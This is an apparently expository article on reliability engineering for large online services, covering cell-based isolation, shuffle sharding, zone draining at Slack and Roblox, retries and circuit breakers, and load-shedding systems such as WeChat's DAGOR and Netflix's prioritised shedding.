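AWS suggests designers ask whether they would rather have 5% of every customer's requests fail or have all requests fail for 5% of customers. Cells produce the second outcome. AWS does not intend a healthy cell to take over a failed cell's customers, which it could do only if it had a copy of their data. If those customers' requests had caused the failure, moving them would bring down the healthy cell too.

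### Shuffle sharding

When servers do not store customers' data, engineers can isolate customers more finely by letting the groups of servers overlap. *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives an example with eight workers (servers or queues). If any worker can serve any customer, a harmful request crashes one worker, moves to the next and eventually stops them all. Dividing the workers into four fixed pairs, or *shards*, limits the damage to one pair and the quarter of customers assigned to it.

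*Shuffle sharding* instead gives each customer a random pair of workers. Eight workers form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs. Suppose one customer's requests disable both its workers. Of the 28 pairs another customer might have, one is the same pair, 12 contain one of the two disabled workers and one of the six healthy ones, and 15 contain only healthy workers.

| Effect on the other customers | Four fixed pairs | Shuffled pairs |
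|---|---|---|
| Both workers disabled | 1 in 4 | 1 in 28 |
| One worker disabled | None | 12 in 28 |
| Neither worker disabled | 3 in 4 | 15 in 28 |
| Requests that fail at the first try | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Requests that still fail after trying the other worker | 1 in 4 | 1 in 28 |

The table assumes that customers divide their requests evenly between their two workers. The share of requests that fails at first is then the same under both schemes, so the whole advantage of shuffling comes from retries. The client has to notice the failure soon enough for a retry to be useful, then try its other worker. The healthy workers also need spare capacity for the retries. If customers are spread evenly over the pairs, the load on each healthy worker rises by about 29%, whereas with fixed pairs it would not rise.

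The advantage also shrinks when several customers cause trouble at once. Two harmful customers with no worker in common would disable four workers, which contain 6 of the 28 pairs. About 21% of customers would then lose service, compared with 50% if two fixed pairs failed.

Larger numbers make a complete overlap very unlikely. If each customer gets k of n workers, the chance that another customer has exactly the same set is

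1 ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) = n! ÷ [k!(n − k)!]

The AWS Architecture Blog compares shuffle sharding to card games, in which each further matching card is much less likely than the last. Amazon developed the method for Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses, because attackers often flood a single customer's domain with traffic. Buying enough filtering equipment to protect every domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Route 53 instead has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. Amazon also ensures that no two domains share more than two servers, so an attack on one domain leaves every other domain at least two working servers. Engineers can move the attacked domain to separate capacity.

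Shuffle sharding is harder to use with stored data, because each customer's data must be on every worker assigned to that customer. It also conflicts with the rule that cells share nothing, so AWS uses it only inside a cell. Cortex's *Shuffle Sharding* describes the use of shuffle sharding in an open-source system for storing monitoring data, where one customer could otherwise make the servers run out of memory for everyone.

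### Zones, regions and static stability

Unlike cells and shards, which separate customers, availability zones separate equipment. AWS describes a zone as one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, up to about 100 km from the other zones in the region. Each region has at least three zones. When AWS planned its second region, it considered a global network in which its storage service would behave as a single system. According to *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (All Things Distributed, 2018), it rejected the idea because errors could have spread between regions. AWS instead built a separate copy of each service in every region, and later divided some services into cells within a zone.

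A service that runs in three zones must still have enough capacity when one fails. If it needs six servers, its engineers can run nine, three in each zone, so that six remain after the loss of any zone. This is an example of *static stability*, the ability to keep working through a failure without having to change anything in response. With z zones, the service needs z ÷ (z − 1) times its normal capacity, so three zones require 50% extra and four require 33%.

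Running six servers and launching two more after a failure would be cheaper but riskier. New servers take time to start, and the four that remain may be overloaded in the meantime. Launching new servers also depends on the control plane, which may be failing too. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* adds that the surviving zones may not have room for them when many customers have lost the same zone.

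*Static stability using Availability Zones*, also from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains how Amazon applies the principle to its rented virtual machines. Each physical host keeps its own copy of the information it needs to direct network traffic, so virtual machines that are already running can still communicate if the control plane fails. The host may miss updates during the failure, such as a new security rule.

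The control planes for AWS's identity service and Route 53 serve the whole world from Northern Virginia, although their data planes run in many locations. A company recovering from a failure in Ireland could therefore be unable to create a login or change an address record because of a problem in Virginia. AWS advises customers to set up logins and records beforehand and, during recovery, to rely only on data-plane functions such as Route 53's automatic health checks.

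Spare capacity does not help if requests keep going to the failed zone, as they do in a gray failure that health checks miss. Suppose a request passes through N services, each spread over three zones, and one zone is faulty. If each service picks a zone at random, the request avoids the faulty one with probability (2/3)ᴺ, which is 44% for two services and 13% for five. If the request stays in the zone where it started, the probability is 67% however many services it uses.

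### Slack: closing a zone in five minutes

Slack, a workplace messaging company, had a network failure on June 30, 2021. A link between one of its zones and several others failed intermittently for 48 minutes, and again for 9 minutes that afternoon. Loading a channel's messages can require hundreds of calls between internal programs, and these calls crossed zones freely, so a fault in one zone caused errors in all of them, according to Slack's account of the redesign that followed.

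Slack's engineers could see from their graphs which zone was at fault, but they did not shut it off. Cooper Bethea, who led the redesign, recalls in Tern Stories' *We Should Be Able to Drain an AZ* that about 1% of requests were failing. Shutting off the zone would have removed a third of Slack's capacity, and nobody had tried it before. Bethea then proposed making it routine to *drain* a zone, which means moving all its traffic elsewhere.

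Slack made each zone work like a cell, so programs call only programs in the same zone where possible. To drain a zone, engineers tell the load balancers at the edge of the network to send new requests elsewhere, in steps as small as 1%. The programs in the drained zone then stop getting work without further instruction. The load balancers are in other regions, so this works even if engineers cannot reach the faulty zone.

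An early version of Slack's system drained zones by making healthy servers report that they were unhealthy. When too many servers did this, the load balancers treated the reports as mistaken and sent traffic to every server again. Slack replaced this method with a separate setting for how much traffic each zone should receive.

Stored data took the most work. Slack's main database keeps several copies of each set of data but accepts changes at only one, so draining a zone means promoting a copy in another zone for thousands of sets. Slack's cache had only one copy of each item, so engineers had to add a copy in every zone. They practiced draining every week and measured how much traffic each service still had in the drained zone, which showed them what to fix next.

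After about a year and a half, Slack had moved its most critical user-facing services to the new design. Bethea says engineers could drain the critical services from a zone in about five minutes. They can do this before they know the cause of a problem, including when a bad release or setting affects one zone. Bethea considers such mistakes much more likely than equipment failure. Slack's account shows that draining works, but it has no outage figures from before and after the move, so readers can't tell how much downtime draining has prevented.

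Slack's zones can replace one another because customers are not assigned to a particular zone. This is also a weakness compared with AWS's cells, because a customer whose requests crash servers could crash them in any zone. Draining one zone would only send those requests to the others.

### Roblox: cells after a 73-hour outage

The gaming platform Roblox was down for 73 hours in October 2021. Roblox traced the outage to Consul, a shared directory that its programs used to find one another (Roblox, 2022). It had only one active data center, so it could not move its users to another.

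Roblox first built a second data center as a standby, then began dividing both data centers into cells of about 1,400 machines. Roblox (2023) describes a design in which each service runs in several cells. Engineers can shut down a faulty cell, erase it and rebuild it automatically from a stored description while the other cells keep running. The company had few spare machines, so it used them to build the first cells, moved work there from existing machines, and then turned the freed machines into the next cells.

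By December 2023, cells handled more than 70% of Roblox's internal service traffic at peak, although they contained only about 30,000 of its 145,000 machines. Roblox had 34 cells by July 2024, according to its *How The Infrastructure Group Drives The Future of Everything We Do* (2024). Roblox (2025) described its move to cells as still under way and said it was experimenting with temporary cells in rented data centers for busy periods.

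Roblox reports that it saved 125 million hours of use a month in the first half of 2023 compared with a year earlier. That figure covers all its reliability work, including the second data center, and the company does not say how much of it came from cells or how many failures stayed within one cell. It also describes an unsolved problem, the "query of death," a request that makes one cell fail and then the next if the system redirects it there. Roblox wanted a way to redirect only the harmless traffic.

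### Why common causes dominate

Consul could bring down all of Roblox because everything depended on it. Even well-separated cells have something in common, and the *beta-factor model*, which engineers use for nuclear plants and other hazardous systems, shows how much this matters. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables every copy, and that the rest are independent. If each of N cells fails with probability p in a given period, the chance that they all fail is about

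βp + [(1 − β)p]ᴺ

Suppose p is 0.01 and a tenth of failures have a common cause. For ten cells, the first term is 0.001 and the second is negligible, so the probability that all ten fail together is about 0.001. If every failure were independent, it would be 10⁻²⁰. With only two cells, the probability would be 0.00108, so adding the other eight barely lowers the chance of a total failure. The extra cells still reduce the harm from a fault that stays in one cell.

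In an engineering lecture, Zio (2025) gives a similar example with components that each fail with probability 0.2. The probability that fifteen of them in parallel all fail is below one in 10 billion. If they share a power supply that fails with probability one in 100,000, the whole system is at least that likely to fail.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states, that a common cause disables every component. A software bug might crash only three cells out of ten. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* also covers more detailed models, some of which allow for partial failures. Engineers have little data for estimating β for software, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value. Even if only one failure in 1,000 had a common cause, ten cells would fail together with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, which is still far more than 10⁻²⁰.

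Cells usually still share the following:

| Shared part | How it can harm every cell | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Router | It stops forwarding requests or sends them to the wrong cell | Very simple code and a local copy of the assignments |
| Code and configuration | The same bug is present everywhere | Updating one cell at a time |
| Identity service | Programs and engineers cannot log in | Creating emergency logins in advance |
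| Name lookup | Programs cannot find the cells' addresses | Setting up backup addresses in advance |
| Operators and their tools | One mistaken command reaches every cell | Tools that can change only one cell at a time |

Zones have the same weakness. According to theCUBE Research, having several zones did not protect customers in the AWS outage of October 2025 because the zones share regional control systems, name lookup and identity services.

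Updating one cell at a time reduces β only for bugs that appear before the update reaches the last cell. It would not help with a bug like the one that took down Azure on February 29, 2012, because the leap day occurs in every cell at the same time.

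## Bulkheads, timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

Cells separate groups of customers, but the programs inside a cell still call one another. When one program slows down, its healthy callers can stop working too. Engineers limit this damage by controlling how many calls each caller makes at once, how long it waits and when it tries again.

### How one slow dependency stops a healthy service

Many servers handle each request with a *thread*, which can do only one thing at a time. While a thread waits for a reply from another program, it cannot serve anyone else. *Little's law*, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of threads in use:

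threads in use = calls per second × seconds per call

Suppose an online shop's server has 200 threads. Each second, it receives 100 requests for product pages, which include recommendations from another service, and 200 requests for other pages. Each request normally holds a thread for 50 milliseconds, so product pages occupy 100 × 0.05 = 5 threads and the other pages occupy 10. If the recommendation service starts taking 5 seconds to reply, product pages need 500 threads and use up the pool in about two seconds. The server now needs 510 threads but has only 200. If it rejects requests at random, about 61% of them fail, including requests for pages without recommendations.

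A bulkhead prevents this by capping calls to the recommendation service at, say, 20 threads, four times the usual need. During the slowdown, those threads complete four calls a second. The server immediately refuses the other 96 calls each second and shows those product pages without recommendations. That leaves 180 threads for the other pages, which need only 10.

Netflix built bulkheads into Hystrix, a Java library it released in 2012. Hystrix gives each dependency its own thread pool, according to InfoQ (2012). It can instead count the calls in progress and refuse any above a limit, but then it cannot enforce a timeout. The default pool has 10 threads and no queue, according to LogicBig's *Spring Cloud*. That is enough for 200 calls a second at 50 ms each, but in a busier service Hystrix would refuse healthy calls until someone enlarged the pool.

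Red Hat Developer's *It takes more than a circuit breaker to create a resilient application* (2017) argues that Nygard meant more by bulkheads than thread pools, and that an application also needs isolation imposed from outside it. For example, if the code that handles one dependency uses up the program's memory, every thread pool in the program fails.

### Timeouts and deadlines

A timeout limits how long a caller waits, which limits how many threads a slow dependency can occupy. At 100 calls a second with a one-second timeout, the dependency can occupy at most 100 threads. In an example from Google, a group of servers with 1,000 threads receives 1,000 requests a second and normally uses 100 threads. If 5% of requests stop completing and the timeout is 100 seconds, those 50 requests a second need 5,000 threads, and the error rate rises to 80.4%. With a one-second timeout, they would need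 50 threads, and only the original 5% would fail.

AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends basing the timeout on measured response times. Engineers choose an acceptable share of healthy calls to cut off, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout to the time within which the other 99.9% finish. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of research, suggests setting it slightly above the time within which 95% of calls finish. That frees threads sooner but cuts off almost 5% of healthy calls, and any retries add load. A very short timeout can turn a small slowdown into an outage, because every call starts to exceed it.

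Engineers also need to know what a timeout covers. One Amazon system had a 20 ms timeout that worked well except just after deployments, because it also covered setting up a secure connection, which took longer than 20 ms on a new server. The team fixed this by opening connections before the server received traffic.

When a request passes through several servers, each needs to pass the remaining time to the next. In Google's example, server A allows 30 seconds for a request and spends 7 before calling server B, so it gives B 23 seconds. B spends 4 and gives server C 19. If B always gave C 20 seconds, C could keep working on a request that A had already abandoned. Google also recommends sending cancellations down the chain, so that servers stop work that is no longer needed.

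### When a retry helps

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of failing, all three attempts will fail for only one request in a million. Retries therefore work well against brief, random faults, such as a lost packet or a restarting machine.

A retry can do harm if the first attempt succeeded. A timeout does not show whether the other program did the work, so repeating a payment might charge the customer twice. AWS advises retrying such operations only if they are *idempotent*, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Its function for launching virtual machines, for example, accepts a token that makes a repeated request safe.

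Retries also cannot create capacity. Google describes a backend that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which return a second later along with 10,100 new ones, so it rejects 200, then 300, and so on. Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025), in *RetryGuard*, derive where this growth ends. If a service with capacity μ receives λ new requests a second, and callers try each request up to k times, the share of attempts it rejects is

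r = (1 − μ/λ)^(1/k)

and the total load is μ ÷ (1 − r). For Google's backend, three attempts per request produce about 12,700 attempts a second, and ten produce about 27,000. About 1% of requests fail in the end, exactly as they would without retries. This assumes that rejecting a request costs nothing. In practice it takes some work, so the backend completes fewer requests than before. Retries can even keep it overloaded after the original surge has passed.

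### Multiplication across layers

The load grows much faster when several layers retry. Suppose a request passes through four layers above a database, and each layer tries its call to the next up to three times. If the database rejects every call, one user's request can produce 3⁴ = 81 database calls. A fifth layer would raise that to 243.

These maximums apply only when every call fails. If each database call fails independently with probability p, the average number of calls for one request is (1 − p⁸¹) ÷ (1 − p).

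| Share of database calls that fail | Average calls per user request |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 56 |
| 100% | 81 |

Retrying at every layer seems fairly harmless during a partial failure, but during an overload the extra calls raise the failure rate, which causes still more retries.

AWS generally retries at only one layer. Retrying at the top repeats work that the lower layers have already done. Google retries at the layer directly above the failure, according to O'Reilly's *Handling Overload*. If three attempts fail there, that layer returns an error that means the layers above should not retry.

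### Backoff, jitter and retry budgets

*Exponential backoff* means waiting longer after each failure, usually twice as long. Backoff alone can leave clients synchronized. If 1,000 clients fail at the same moment and all wait 50 ms, they all return together. *Jitter* spreads them out by making the wait random. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula in the company's client libraries, where n is 0 for the first retry:

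delay = random number from 0 to 1 × min(20 seconds, base × 2ⁿ)

The base retry delay is 50 ms for brief faults. It is one second when the service has refused a request for exceeding a rate limit, because the service needs time to recover.

A *retry budget* limits how many retries are sent, whereas backoff and jitter only change when they arrive. By default, Finagle, Twitter's library for calls between programs, allows retries for 20% of requests plus at least 10 retries a second (Oliver, 2016, *Retry Budgets*). Google limits each client's retries to 10% of its requests. In a severe overload, three attempts per request could almost triple the load, but the 10% limit keeps it to about 1.1 times its original size.

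AWS's libraries limit retries with a *token bucket*. Each client starts with 500 tokens and uses 14 for each retry after a brief fault. A successful retry returns the tokens it used, and a request that succeeds on the first attempt adds one. When the tokens run out, the client sends each request only once. Some of the libraries, including those for Python and Java, previously defaulted to an older mode without a standard retry budget. AWS announced the change in May 2026 and made it the default on November 10, although availability varies by library.

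### Tests of retry settings

Tavori and colleagues tested the earlier AWS settings on a small web application. Each request started a program on Lambda, AWS's service for running code on demand, and the program wrote to a DynamoDB database. When traffic increased by 200%, Lambda scaled up almost immediately, but the database took nearly 20 minutes. In the meantime, the programs kept retrying rejected writes, and AWS charged for the time they spent waiting.

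The researchers also tested their own controller, RetryGuard, which turns off retries when too many requests fail for a sustained period. They ran each experiment three times.

| Retry setting | Retries per request | Requests rejected | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy, then the Python default | 2.09 | 19.8% | 10.29 |
| Standard, with backoff and jitter | 1.08 | 19.4% | 3.29 |
| Adaptive, with a rate limit | 0.52 | 19.6% | 1.67 |
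| RetryGuard | 0.05 | 18.8% | 1.00 |

The rejection rate hardly changed, as the formula predicts, so customers paid up to ten times as much for almost no benefit. In a second test, on a sample application with several services, turning on RetryGuard reduced the peak number of program copies from 616 to 209. The researchers chose situations in which a dependency stayed short of capacity, which is when retries help least. RetryGuard can also do harm under ordinary load. When the researchers made it react faster, the rejection rate rose from 1.0% to 5.3%.

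*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) simulated a chain of five services, each normally running at half its capacity. When three of them failed 60% of requests, 55.4% of requests succeeded without retries but only 41.5% with three retries, backoff and jitter. The paper's explanation is that retries used capacity that new requests needed. This seems incomplete, because retries raised the load by at most 34%, which should have left the services with capacity to spare. By contrast, *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) found that three retries gave the highest success rate in a simulation where calls failed at random and the server never became overloaded.

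Mehan and Saluja also searched the code of 200 popular open-source Python projects and found 113 retry settings in 23 of them. Only one setting used jitter, although jitter is standard advice and takes about one line of code. Of all the settings, 31% retried immediately, and of the 73 that stated a number of retries, 44% allowed more than five. These percentages are rough, because the search missed many hand-written retry loops and three projects supplied 44% of the settings.

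### The circuit breaker

A budget limits retries, but first attempts continue. A circuit breaker can stop both. It has three states:

| State | What the client does | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Sends calls normally and counts failures | Opens when failures pass a threshold |
| Open | Returns an error at once, without sending the call | Becomes half-open after a fixed wait |
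| Half-open | Sends a few test calls | Closes if they succeed, opens again if they fail |

Hystrix opens the breaker if more than half the requests in a 10-second window fail, provided there were at least 20. In the shop example with a one-second timeout, the first failures appear one second after the slowdown begins. Earlier successes still count for up to 10 seconds, so failures become the majority only about five and a half seconds after the slowdown begins. Until then, slow calls can occupy 100 threads, so the server still needs a bulkhead. Once the breaker opens, product pages load immediately without recommendations, and the load on the recommendation service falls.

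Hystrix gave Java programmers a ready-made version of the pattern that Nygard had popularized. More recently, engineers have moved some of this work into *service meshes*, layers of small programs that carry calls between services, so that developers do not have to write it into each application. Mehan and Saluja note that two such tools, Envoy and Linkerd, offer retry budgets. Each of these programs still bases its decisions only on the calls it handles.

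### When only one shard is failing

Engineers divide large services so that one part can fail without the others, but a circuit breaker can undo this. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022) imagines a database with three shards, one of which is overloaded. If each shard receives a third of all calls, a breaker with a 50% threshold stays closed even if every call to the overloaded shard fails. A breaker with a 10% threshold opens, but it blocks calls to the two healthy shards as well. When it later sends a single test call, there is a two-in-three chance that the call reaches a healthy shard and succeeds, in which case the breaker closes and soon opens again because the third shard is still overloaded.

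The same thing can happen when one cell fails. A separate breaker for each shard or cell would avoid the problem, but the client would have to identify which shard or cell handles each request. Brooker thinks clients should mostly not have this much information about the services they call. A cell router does have it, but separate breakers would complicate a component that AWS wants to keep as simple as possible.

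The IEEE Computer Society points out that when a whole service is only partly overloaded, a breaker can also delay recovery by blocking all requests, including some the service may still be able to handle. AWS adds that switching between two modes of operation makes a system hard to test.

Some of Brooker's readers suggested a breaker that stops only retries and always sends first attempts. In his simulation, this added no load at high failure rates. But when he divided the same traffic among 1,000 clients, each made too few requests to estimate the failure rate well, and the breakers opened too early. Token buckets stopped retries too late, because each client started with a full bucket and took too long to empty it.

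AWS prefers token buckets, but a single failing shard affects them too. AWS says its bucket begins to drain when about 22% of requests fail, which is consistent with each attempt failing at random. If one shard is down, every attempt to reach it fails. Each request to that shard is retried twice and uses 28 tokens, while each success elsewhere adds one, so the bucket drains once more than 1 in 29 requests (3.4%) go to that shard. Customers of the healthy shards then lose their retries but keep their first attempts, which a conventional circuit breaker would block.

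### Fallbacks

When a call fails or a breaker is open, the program may use a *fallback*, a different way to get a result. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why Amazon almost never does this. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping site began showing shipping speeds, which its web servers read from caches. If a cache failed, the servers queried the supply-chain database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The queries locked up the database, which took down the whole site and stopped Amazon's warehouses around the world, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the display of shipping speeds.

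Testing one server would not have revealed the danger, because the database could handle a few servers without caches. AWS argues that fallbacks are generally hard to test, and that they run so rarely that bugs can stay hidden for years. It prefers to improve the main path, or to return an error and let the caller decide what to do.

DoorDash, a delivery company, defends fallbacks because retries and healthy replicas cannot help when the connection itself has failed. AWS also gives advice closer to this view. Its *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends designing services to keep working when a dependency fails.

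These positions are easier to reconcile when we consider how much work the fallback creates. Leaving recommendations off a page creates almost none, so it is safe even if every server does it at once. Amazon's fallback sent the full load to a database that couldn't handle it without a cache. That kind of fallback is safe only if the second system can handle all the traffic, and engineers have to keep checking that it can.

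When Amazon cannot avoid a fallback, it runs the main and fallback paths all the time and uses results from each, so that a fault in either shows up early. It can also deliver data before anyone needs it. For example, AWS sends its virtual machines login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so programs can keep using them if the delivery system fails.

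## Rate limits, load shedding and backpressure

Timeouts, retry budgets and circuit breakers depend on callers behaving well, so a server that receives more requests than it can handle also has to protect itself. A rate limit sets how many requests each caller may send in a given time. Load shedding means refusing some requests so the server can answer the others in time. Backpressure is a signal from an overloaded server that makes its callers send less.

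### Why delay rises sharply near capacity

In the simplest model of a queue, one server handles one request at a time, and both the gaps between arrivals and the work per request vary at random. If the server can handle μ requests a second on average and λ arrive, the mean time from arrival to reply is

T = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

For a server that can handle 100 requests a second, this gives:

| Arrivals per second | Mean time to reply | Average number of requests waiting or in progress |
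|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 1 |
| 80 | 50 ms | 4 |
| 95 | 200 ms | 19 |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 |

If a server can handle 100 requests a second, going from 80 requests a second to 99 adds less than a quarter to the load but makes replies take 20 times as long. Random bursts leave a backlog, which the server can clear only with its spare capacity, and that falls from 20 requests a second to one. Steadier traffic or more servers would shorten the delays, but delays would still rise steeply near capacity.

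### Work that nobody is waiting for

When requests arrive faster than a server can handle them, the queue keeps growing. Suppose the same server, which can handle 100 requests a second, receives 110 a second for one minute, then 90 a second. Callers give up after two seconds, but the server still processes their requests in order. Ignoring random variation, the queue grows by 10 requests a second. After 20 seconds it holds 200 requests, which is two seconds of work, so callers whose requests arrive from then on give up before the reply comes. The queue peaks at 600 and takes another 40 seconds to shrink back to 200.

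During those 80 seconds, about 8,000 requests arrive and all fail, although the server is busy throughout. Its *goodput*, the rate at which it completes useful work, is zero. If the server had refused 10 requests a second during the surge, it would have turned away 600 and answered the rest.

### Token buckets and quotas

The usual way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket, which the previous section used to limit retries. Here each request uses one token, and the bucket refills at a steady rate up to a fixed maximum. The table shows a bucket that starts full with 20 tokens and gains 5 at the start of every second after the first.

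| Second | Tokens available | Requests | Admitted | Refused | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In second 2, the bucket overflows, so it holds 20 tokens instead of 22. The customer can send a burst of 20 requests but cannot sustain more than 5 a second.

Setting quotas by number of requests works poorly when some need far more processing than others. Google found that the processing a request needs can also change suddenly, for example when a new software version handles it more efficiently, so it sets quotas in processor time. Its chapter for O'Reilly gives the example of a service with 10,000 processors that allows Gmail and Calendar 4,000 processor-seconds per second each, Android 3,000 and Google+ 2,000. These quotas total 13,000, more than the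 service's capacity, because Google expects the customers will rarely all reach their limits at once. If they do, the service can be overloaded while every customer is within its quota, so it also needs a limit based on its own condition.

### Limits on work in progress

A *concurrency limit* caps how many requests a server has accepted but not yet finished. If a server handles 100 requests a second and holds at most 20 unfinished requests, a new request waits about 200 ms at worst. When a fault halves the server's speed, a rate limit of 100 a second would still admit twice what the server can handle. The concurrency limit admits a new request only when an old one finishes, so the admission rate automatically falls to 50 a second.

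The right limit changes with the software and the traffic. *Cinnamon* (Thomsen, Gavrilenko and Nielsen) describes a load shedder at Uber that tunes its limit automatically.

A *bounded queue* applies the same idea to waiting requests and refuses new ones when it is full. The longest wait is the queue's maximum length divided by the server's capacity, and it should be well below the callers' timeout. A queue of 500 in front of the 100-a-second server would allow a wait of five seconds, which is too long for callers that time out after two.

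Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* warns that throttling only at the gateway may protect one component while moving the overload to another.

### Refusing requests before they are sent

Refusing a request also takes work. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second, and a refusal takes a tenth as much work as a full reply. If 200 requests arrive each second, the server can answer about 89 of them. At 500 it can answer about 56, and at 1,000 it can answer none because refusals use all its capacity.

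Google therefore makes clients refuse some of their own requests, a method it calls *adaptive throttling*. Each client counts how many requests its application attempted in the last two minutes and how many the server accepted. It then rejects each new request with probability

max(0, (requests − K × accepts) ÷ (requests + 1))

where K sets how far attempts may exceed acceptances before the client starts rejecting. Capucho (2016), in *Enhance the quality of your API calls with Client-Side Throttling*, works through a case with 1,000 requests, 600 accepts and K = 1.4. The probability is (1,000 − 840) ÷ 1,001, or about 16%. The client then sends roughly 840 of every 1,000 requests, and the server refuses 240 of those. If the application attempted 10,000 requests while the server still accepted 600, the probability would rise to 92%, and the client would still send about 840.

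Google usually sets K to 2, which would let all 1,000 requests through in Capucho's case. In a severe overload, the server then refuses one request for each one it accepts. This wastes more of the server's time than a lower K would, but clients notice sooner when the server has recovered. The method needs no extra messages. It works less well for clients that send requests only occasionally, because their counts give them little information about the server's current state.

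### DAGOR: refusing whole tasks

Refusing requests at random wastes a lot of work when one task needs several requests to succeed. Suppose each task calls an overloaded service twice, and the service refuses half of all calls. Only a quarter of the tasks get both answers, although the service has enough capacity to complete half of them. The rest of its work goes into tasks that fail.

*Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Chinese messaging and payment app WeChat avoids this with a system called DAGOR. At the time, WeChat ran more than 3,000 services on over 20,000 machines, and its traffic around the Lunar New Year could reach ten times the daily average. DAGOR gives each user request two priorities when it enters the system. The first depends on the action, with logging in ranked highest and payments ranked above messages.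 The second is one of 128 levels computed from the user's ID. Every later call for that request carries the same priorities, so a service that accepts the request's first call will very probably accept its second.

Each server measures how long requests wait before it starts on them, averaged over one second or 2,000 requests, whichever comes first. If the average exceeds 20 ms, the server counts as overloaded and raises the minimum priority for admission to accept 5% fewer requests in the next period. Otherwise it lowers the minimum to accept slightly more. As a form of backpressure, the server also includes its current minimum priority in every reply, and callers stop sending requests that fall below it.

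WeChat chose waiting time over total response time because response time also includes delays in other services, which can make a healthy server look overloaded. In a test with a service that could handle about 750 requests a second, a version of DAGOR based on response time began refusing requests at 630 a second, while the version based on waiting time began at 750.

Zhou and colleagues also compared DAGOR with the earlier methods CoDel, which drops requests that have waited too long, and SEDA, which adjusts how fast clients send requests. When each task made one call to the overloaded service, all three performed about equally well. With two calls per task, DAGOR's success rate was around 50% higher than the other two, and its lead grew with three and four calls. The researchers gave every request the same action priority, so this advantage came mainly from treating all of a user's calls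 alike.

### Breakwater: permission to send

Some services keep their data in memory and answer in microseconds, so refusing a request costs almost as much as answering it. For these, Cho, Saeed and colleagues (2020), in *Overload Control for μs-Scale RPCs with Breakwater*, propose that clients send nothing without permission. The server issues *credits*, each good for one request. If requests wait less than a target time, the server adds credits. If they wait longer, it multiplies the total by

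max(1 − β × (delay − target) ÷ target, 0.5)

where β sets how strongly it reacts. With β at 2%, a delay of twice the target cuts the credits by 2%, and no single step cuts them by more than half.

Tracking exactly which clients have requests to send would take too many messages, so the server estimates demand from what they last reported. It issues credits for more requests than it can serve, since some will go unused. Occasionally too many clients use their credits at once, and the server drops the excess requests.

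Cho and colleagues tested Breakwater with 1,000 simulated clients and one server that could handle about 850,000 requests a second. When demand jumped to 1.4 times capacity, Breakwater settled in under 20 ms. DAGOR took 500 ms and SEDA 1.58 seconds, because overload signals reached their clients too late. The differences under steady load were smaller. When 10,000 clients loaded a real in-memory store to twice its capacity, Breakwater's goodput was 14.3% higher than DAGOR's and 5% higher than SEDA's.

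These tests used a single service, so they didn't cover the multi-call tasks that DAGOR was built for. Breakwater can protect each service in a chain, but if one in the middle refuses a request, the work of the earlier ones is lost. *Rajomon*, published in 2025 by Xing, Giannoukos and colleagues, addresses this with a market. Clients receive tokens at a fixed rate and attach them to their requests. Each service sets a token price for each kind of request and rejects any request that carries too few. Clients hold back requests when they don't have enough tokens to meet the price.

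### Netflix: spare capacity inside the traffic

Netflix's gateway gives each request a priority score from 1 to 100 and, when a backend is in trouble, first drops the lowest-priority requests, which are the ones viewers are least likely to miss. According to TVBEurope's *Netflix details its prioritised load shedding to keep streams uninterrupted*, a failure in 2019 kept viewers from watching. In a similar failure in 2020, the gateway shed traffic until the service recovered, and viewers could still play videos. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the two failures may have differed in severity.

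Mendiratta, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Netflix Reliability with Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding*, extended the method from the gateway to individual services. One of these, PlayAPI, receives requests sent when a viewer presses play and "pre-fetch" requests, which the app sends earlier in case the viewer does. According to a summary on thenote.app, viewers' own requests can use all of PlayAPI's capacity, while pre-fetch requests get only what is left.

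Low-priority traffic thus gives Netflix slack at no extra cost, since it can drop that traffic whenever it needs the room. The slack matters most while Netflix is still adding capacity. *Techniques to weather demand shifts* (2025), a set of slides by a Netflix engineer, reports that the company's top tier of services took 8 to 15 minutes to recover from a tenfold jump in load before tuning, and still took 3 to 4 minutes afterward.

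### Who is refused

With quotas, a service refuses requests from any customer who exceeds an agreed share, so an overload affects the customer who caused it and not the others. With priorities, it refuses the requests the company considers least important. Google uses four priority levels. The top two cover requests whose failure users would notice, and teams are expected to have enough capacity for all of them. The lower two cover work that can wait, such as overnight processing. A server refuses a customer's requests at one level only if it is already refusing all of that customer's requests at lower levels.

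When teams set their own priority levels, each has a reason to rate its own work highly. WeChat once let developers adjust priorities for their own services, but withdrew the option because it proved error-prone and hard to manage across teams. It now assigns priorities where requests enter the system, using a short list that changes once or twice a year. The ranking partly reflects user complaints. When payments and messaging were down for similar periods, users complained 100 times as much about payments.

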